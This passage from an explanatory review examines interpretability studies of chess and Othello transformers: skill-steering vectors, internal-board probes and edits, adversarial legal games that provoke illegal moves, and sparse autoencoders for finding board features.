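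To test his explanation, Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings. It classified 99.4% of them as games by weak players. This fits his explanation but proves little by itself, because Karvonen had trained the probe on normal human games and it can only classify a game as weak or strong, however strange the game is. Random moves look more like weak play than strong play.

The skill vector provides better evidence for Karvonen's account, which implies that the model was imitating weak players after random openings. Adding the vector raised the 16-layer model's win rate in those games to 43.2%, 2.6 times the unedited rate, and doubled the 8-layer model's. If the vector simply improved play in general, it should also have helped a lot from the normal starting position, especially for the 8-layer model, which was scoring only half the possible points there. But it helped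 much less there than after random openings.

This result also suggests that the skill probe detects more than the choice of opening, a habit that goes with skill. A vector that represented only that choice would be of little use after 20 random moves, so the skill vector must also affect the quality of later moves.

### The half that did not come back

The vector recovers 26.5 of the 52.9 percentage points that the 16-layer model lost, and 15.6 of the 33.9 that the 8-layer model lost. Measured in Elo, it recovers about 55% of the loss for both models.

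The same LessWrong commenter questioned whether the remaining gap between 43.2% and 69.6% was a real loss. Twenty random moves might give either side a large advantage by luck and push any contest towards 50%, so 43.2% could be close to the best that even an unimpaired model would achieve. That could explain why the vector seemed to reverse only half of the original fall, but not the fall itself, since levelling the contest would have brought 69.6% down towards 50%, not to 16.7%.

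Karvonen, who posts on LessWrong as karvonenadam, tested this by having different levels of Stockfish play each other, with 5,000 games per figure and a margin of error of about one point. The stronger side's win rates were:

| Random moves | Level 2 against level 0 | Level 15 against level 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.2% | 65.5% |
| 20 | 81.2% | 72.8% |
| 40 | 77.9% | 67.5% |

At the low levels, which are closest to Chess-GPT's strength, 20 random moves made no difference. At the higher levels they increased the stronger side's advantage, the opposite of what the commenter had predicted. Karvonen wasn't sure why, but noted that the stronger side always played White and that a random position may favour whoever moves first. Random openings don't always even out the two sides' chances, so most of the remaining loss needs another explanation.

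Karvonen finds it difficult to tell whether Chess-GPT is worse at chess in positions so unlike its training games, or still has the ability and needs a better edit to bring it out. The larger model gained more from the vector, which he took as a sign that it had more hidden ability.

Later work on a different model shows that a simple edit can leave a lot of ability unused. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied Maia-2, a transformer that receives a board and the players' ratings and predicts the move a human at that level would make. They chose positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to a piece, were about 96% accurate at every rating. The team then tried several ways to get the best move out of the model in the lowest rating band:

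| Change to Maia-2 | Best move found |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Steering with random features | 16.3% |
| Steering with features related to the relevant concept | 42.7% |
| Retraining only the final layer | 82.8% |

Steering recovered less than half of what retraining did. If Chess-GPT is similar, its limit may be far above a 43.2% win rate. The small effect of random steering makes it less likely that an arbitrary vector would have produced Karvonen's improvements.

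But Jiao and colleagues picked positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high rating, so they knew it had the ability. Maia-2 also receives the board directly, while Chess-GPT has to reconstruct it from the moves and may lose track of some pieces after an opening unlike any it has seen. Balogh and Jelasity have since found that well-chosen sequences of legal moves can make similar models play illegal moves. Running the board probe after random openings would show whether Chess-GPT still represented the pieces on the right squares, but Karvonen reports no such test.

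## Whether the internal board governs the moves: tests from 2024 to 2026

Karvonen's deletion test gave good evidence that Chess-GPT's later layers use the board that a linear probe reads, although suppressing the deleted piece's moves could explain most of the effect. Two studies from early 2026 tested other chess models more extensively and reached conflicting conclusions. One edited the internal board in half a million cases and found that the moves followed the edits. The other searched for games that make models play illegal moves and concluded that the probed board has no causal role in most of those models.

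### A larger deletion test

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer GPT on 94 million Lichess games. The model takes moves in "e2e4" notation, with each square as one token. In 498,058 cases, the team identified the square the model was most likely to output next and subtracted the probe's direction for the piece on it.

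Karvonen had sampled complete moves and counted the legal ones, whereas Davis and colleagues added up the probability of every token that could form part of a legal move. For example, if the model gives 60% to a bishop on c1 and 40% to other pieces that can move, its legal probability on a board without the bishop is 0.40. The measured average without an edit was 0.41, on a second batch of 403,848 cases. With the edit, it was 0.89.

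Random vectors of the same length left the model's first choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05% for the probe's vector. The team also tried adding the model's own activations from six tokens later in the game. This damaged its play, and its moves were legal with probability 0.55 on the current board and 0.62 on the later one.

As in Karvonen's test, suppressing the deleted piece's moves could explain most of the rise to 0.89. One example avoids this problem because the edit changes only Black's pawns and the next move is White's. After 1.e4 d5, the model gives 75.8% of its probability to White's pawn on e4, which can capture on d5. Davis and colleagues subtracted the directions for black pawns on d5 and e7 and added those for black pawns on d7 and e5. This turns the position into the one after 1.e4 e5, where the e4 pawn has no legal move. The edited model gave that pawn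 almost no probability and put 76% on the pawn on d2, so the model's predictions for White apparently depended on where Black's pawns stood.

This is only one example, and the edit did not fully reproduce the new position. After a real 1.e4 e5, most players bring out the knight from g1, so a model trained on Lichess games should predict that move. The edited model preferred a legal but much less common pawn move.

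A random vector is also a weak control, as a 2026 study of pins illustrates. A pinned piece cannot move without exposing its own king. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that evaluates moves without searching ahead. A linear probe detected pins much better than its baselines did, and adding the pin direction changed the model's evaluations. The study also tested a placebo direction, for the broader case of a king in line with a rook, bishop or queen. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the pin direction but had a larger effect at the same strength. The model's recommended move rarely changed.

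*Fork around and find out part 3* describes a similar correction to a claim about Maia-3, another chess transformer. More careful probes showed that one attention head mainly suppresses pointless knight moves, although earlier interventions had suggested that it detects knight forks.

The deletion results are stronger than the pin result in one respect, because the edits almost always changed the model's first choice. But Davis and colleagues' comparisons don't include a control as demanding as the placebo, such as deleting a different piece and checking that the model still chooses its original move.

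### Where the board can be read and where it matters

The preprint of *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) also compares probes and edits across layers. Probes are most accurate at layers 7 and 8, where they classify 95% of squares correctly. Edits work best at layers 3 to 7. They have very little effect at layer 1 and become less effective after layer 7. The preprint's explanation is that early edits come before the model has encoded the board, and late edits come after the model has used it.

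A probe's accuracy at a layer doesn't show whether the model uses the board there. The probe gets 94% of squares right at layer 12 and 90% at layer 3, yet edits work better at layer 3. Karvonen's single-layer edits followed the same pattern, with the best result at layer 5 of 8 and almost no gain at the last layer. Othello-GPT seems similar. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that the model uses its linear board causally in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

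Davis and colleagues also checked whether the activations depend on the position or on the moves that led to it. They collected different move sequences that end in the same position and measured the cosine similarity between their activations, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.04 higher than for unrelated sequences before the first layer and 0.70 higher after the last.

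They conclude that the activations are independent of the path, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Sequences that reach the same position usually contain many of the same moves in a different order, so their activations would be more alike than those of unrelated games even without an internal board. A fairer comparison would use games that share as many moves but end in different positions. Still, the large increase with depth is what we would expect if the model gradually turns a list of moves into a position.

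### Legal games that lead to illegal moves

Balogh and Jelasity tested a stricter property called soundness. A model is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves from which the game can continue. A single counterexample disproves soundness, however rare it is in ordinary games. The definition doesn't require the model to be able to produce every legal game, because in general no learner can acquire both that ability and soundness from examples alone.

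They trained 24 models, combining six sets of games with four training methods. Two of the sets were Karvonen's Lichess and Stockfish games, and three consisted of random games. An adversary then played White against each model and chose only legal moves. Two of their adversaries matter most here:

- The illegal-move adversary looks at every legal move and finds the most probable illegal reply to each. If that reply would have a probability of 2% after one move and 30% after another, it plays the second.
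- The probe-error adversary plays the move after which a linear probe's reading of the board is most wrong. If the model chose its moves from the board that the probe reads, this should also produce illegal replies.

None of the 24 models was sound. The closest to Chess-GPT is the one trained to predict the next token in Lichess games, which made legal moves 99.85% of the time on ordinary test games. The table gives the share of games in which each opponent made it fail, counting moves by both players in the openings:

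| Opening | Illegal-move adversary | Probe-error adversary | Random legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 moves from a training game | about 39% | about 6% | 10.7% |
| 20 random moves | 66.7% | 8.0% | 24.4% |
| 40 random moves | 78.5% | 14.8% | 36.0% |
| 60 random moves | 86.4% | 24.5% | 49.5% |

The random openings are longer than the normal ones as well as less familiar, so comparing the first two rows doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity. But the failure rate more than doubles even against an opponent who isn't trying to cause errors.

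The probe-error adversary made the probe less accurate but caused fewer failures than random moves did. This means the model isn't especially likely to fail in positions where the probe is inaccurate. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the probed board has little to do with the model's choice of move.

Random games produced the more reliable models in the Othello studies, but not in this chess test. The illegal-move adversary beat the model trained on 10 million random games 97.2% of the time and the Lichess model about 39% of the time. These figures overstate the difference, because Balogh and Jelasity also count declaring the game over too early as a failure. For the random-game model, illegal moves account for 44.5 of those 97.2 percentage points.

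### The case against a causal board

Balogh and Jelasity support their conclusion with three further results. First, they compared the gradients of the probe's error and the model's prediction error. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the last layer's activations would increase that error fastest. The two gradients were almost perpendicular in all 24 models, with an average cosine similarity between 0 and 0.034. The researchers infer that the probe and the prediction rely on independent parts of the activations.

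This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gradients could be perpendicular even if the model used its internal board to choose moves. The Lichess model's moves are almost always legal, so most of its remaining prediction error comes from failing to predict which legal move the player chose. A change that makes Nf3 more probable than d4 need not make the probe's board more accurate.

The second result concerns the illegal moves that the probe-error adversary provoked. These moves should have been legal on the board the probe reads if the model had applied the rules correctly to that board. The paper reports a figure of 19.3% for the Lichess model but gives two conflicting descriptions of it, as the share of illegal moves that were legal on the probe's board and as the share that were illegal there too.

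The first description fits the numbers. For a Lichess model trained together with its probe, the figure is only 2.3%. That probe reads almost every square correctly, so a move that is illegal on the real board is almost always illegal on the probe's board too. The 2.3% must therefore be the share of illegal moves that were legal on the probe's board. Under this description, the probe's mistakes could account for at most about a fifth of the ordinary Lichess model's illegal moves.

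The third result is that training the model and the probe together made the probe's reading of the board from the last layer almost perfect but barely improved the legality of the model's moves. After 20 random moves, the illegal-move adversary still succeeded in 65.9% of games against the jointly trained model, compared with 66.7% against the ordinary model.

They also compared the legal moves on the probe's board with the moves the model gives a probability of at least 1%, and found large disagreements. For models trained on human games, these disagreements are weak evidence about whether the board governs the moves, because people rarely play most of the legal moves in a position.

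### Can both studies be right?

Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, but the successful edits changed the middle layers. After the last layer, the model only converts activations into token probabilities, so no later layer can use a board to work out a move. The editing experiments also suggest that the board has little influence in the last layer. The two sets of results may therefore be compatible. The model could choose its moves using a board in the middle layers and keep a copy in the last layer that no longer affects the output. This is an inference, since the studies used different models. Repeating the probe-error attack with a probe on a middle layer would test it.

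Failures of soundness need a separate explanation because a model can represent the board correctly and still misapply the rules. Of the errors Balogh and Jelasity classify, only attempts to move from an empty square or move an opponent's piece clearly indicate a wrong board. The most common types in every model included moving a piece that cannot move, perhaps because it is blocked or must respond to a check. They also included a mixed group of errors, such as jumping over pieces or castling illegally. Either a wrong board or a poor grasp of the rules could cause these common errors.

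Karvonen wrote in January 2024 that Chess-GPT learns a diverse set of rules, including castling, en passant and pins. The model could follow these rules in ordinary games and still break them in some other positions.

A model can play illegal moves even when it doesn't have to reconstruct the board. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, gave small models the position directly and trained them to output the best move. On checkmate puzzles, a model trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions gave valid moves 98.5% of the time, while one trained on about 55,000 positions from Stockfish games did so 28.3% of the time. The training sets differed in both size and kind of position, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two.

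Karvonen attributed Chess-GPT's poor play after random openings to imitation of weak players. Imitation can explain bad moves but not illegal ones, because even the weakest players in the training games made only legal moves. The increase in illegal moves after random openings therefore suggests that these models lose some competence in unfamiliar positions. Chess-GPT may also lose some competence, which would explain part of the drop in performance that Karvonen's skill vector did not recover, though this is an inference from different models.

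Early endings are an exception, because imitation can explain them. About 70% of the Lichess games end before the rules require it, usually because a player resigns or both agree to a draw. When White played the moves to which the Lichess model gave the highest probability, the model failed in 28.7% of games, and early endings accounted for 21.2 of those percentage points. But in most of the other attacks, illegal moves caused the large majority of failures.

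### How the board may be computed

An internal board that is accurate in ordinary games but less reliable in strange ones could come from many rules that are usually right. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a July 2024 post that Karvonen co-wrote, proposes this for Othello-GPT. Roughly, one rule found in the first two layers is that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 are more likely to belong to that player. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 already belonged to the player now to move, and later layers then have to correct the result.

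The post also describes how the model gets from the board to a move. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. Individual neurons in layers 4 to 6 detect about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corner squares, for example, are rarely legal early in the game.

A reader objected that many local checks can still make up an exact algorithm. A program that tests every square for legal moves would look much the same if it ran all its tests at once, as a transformer has to. Another commenter noted that working out an Othello board move by move takes up to 60 sequential steps, while Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so the model may have too few layers for the step-by-step procedure a programmer would write. However, the individual rules make mistakes that an exact algorithm's checks would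 not, which favours the view that the model uses heuristics.

The later study *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* found that short logical rules describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. The others seem to take part in less rule-like computations. Removing the neurons for a pattern weakened the model's prediction of the corresponding move more when that pattern made the move legal than when another pattern did. In most cases the move kept much of its probability, so the model must have other ways to find it.

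Chess moves don't flip pieces as Othello moves do, so tracking the board requires different rules. In *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (2025), Mei proposes an algorithm for how a GPT-2-style model trained on PGN strings computes the board.

### Finding the board without labels

Researchers have to give a linear probe labels for the board features it should find. They use sparse autoencoders to look for such features without labels. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation vector x as a sum, x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b, in which each d is the direction of a feature, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant vector. Training keeps most of the f values at zero, which researchers hope will give each remaining feature a clear meaning.

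It is hard to judge whether this works in ordinary language models, because nobody has a full list of the features it should find. Board games supply part of such a list. Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on the 8-layer Chess-GPT and as many on Othello-GPT. They graded them in two ways. For board reconstruction, they took the features that were at least 95% reliable as signs of a particular piece on a particular square and used them to rebuild the board. For coverage, they found the single best feature for each piece and square and averaged the F1 scores. The best chess results were:

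| | Board reconstruction (F1) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, random weights | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Sparse autoencoder, trained model | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The autoencoders recovered much of the board without being trained on board labels, and the near-zero score with random weights shows that this result depended on what the model had learned. They also found broader features, such as one for a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board. But the low coverage means that for many combinations of piece and square, no single feature was a good match.

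Sparse autoencoders were almost useless for edits. Davis and colleagues used them to build deletion vectors in two ways, and neither raised the legal probability on the altered board much above the 0.41 measured without an edit. They suggest that nothing in an autoencoder's training makes it divide the activations into pieces and squares.

Their other measurements point to two more specific problems. At layers 3 to 7, where ordinary edits work best, probes trained on the autoencoders' features got only 78 to 81% of squares right, little better than the 78% a linear probe gets before the first layer. The autoencoders also had only about 14 active features at a time on average, too few to have a separate one for each piece on a crowded board, which can hold 32, so less sparse autoencoders might have done better.
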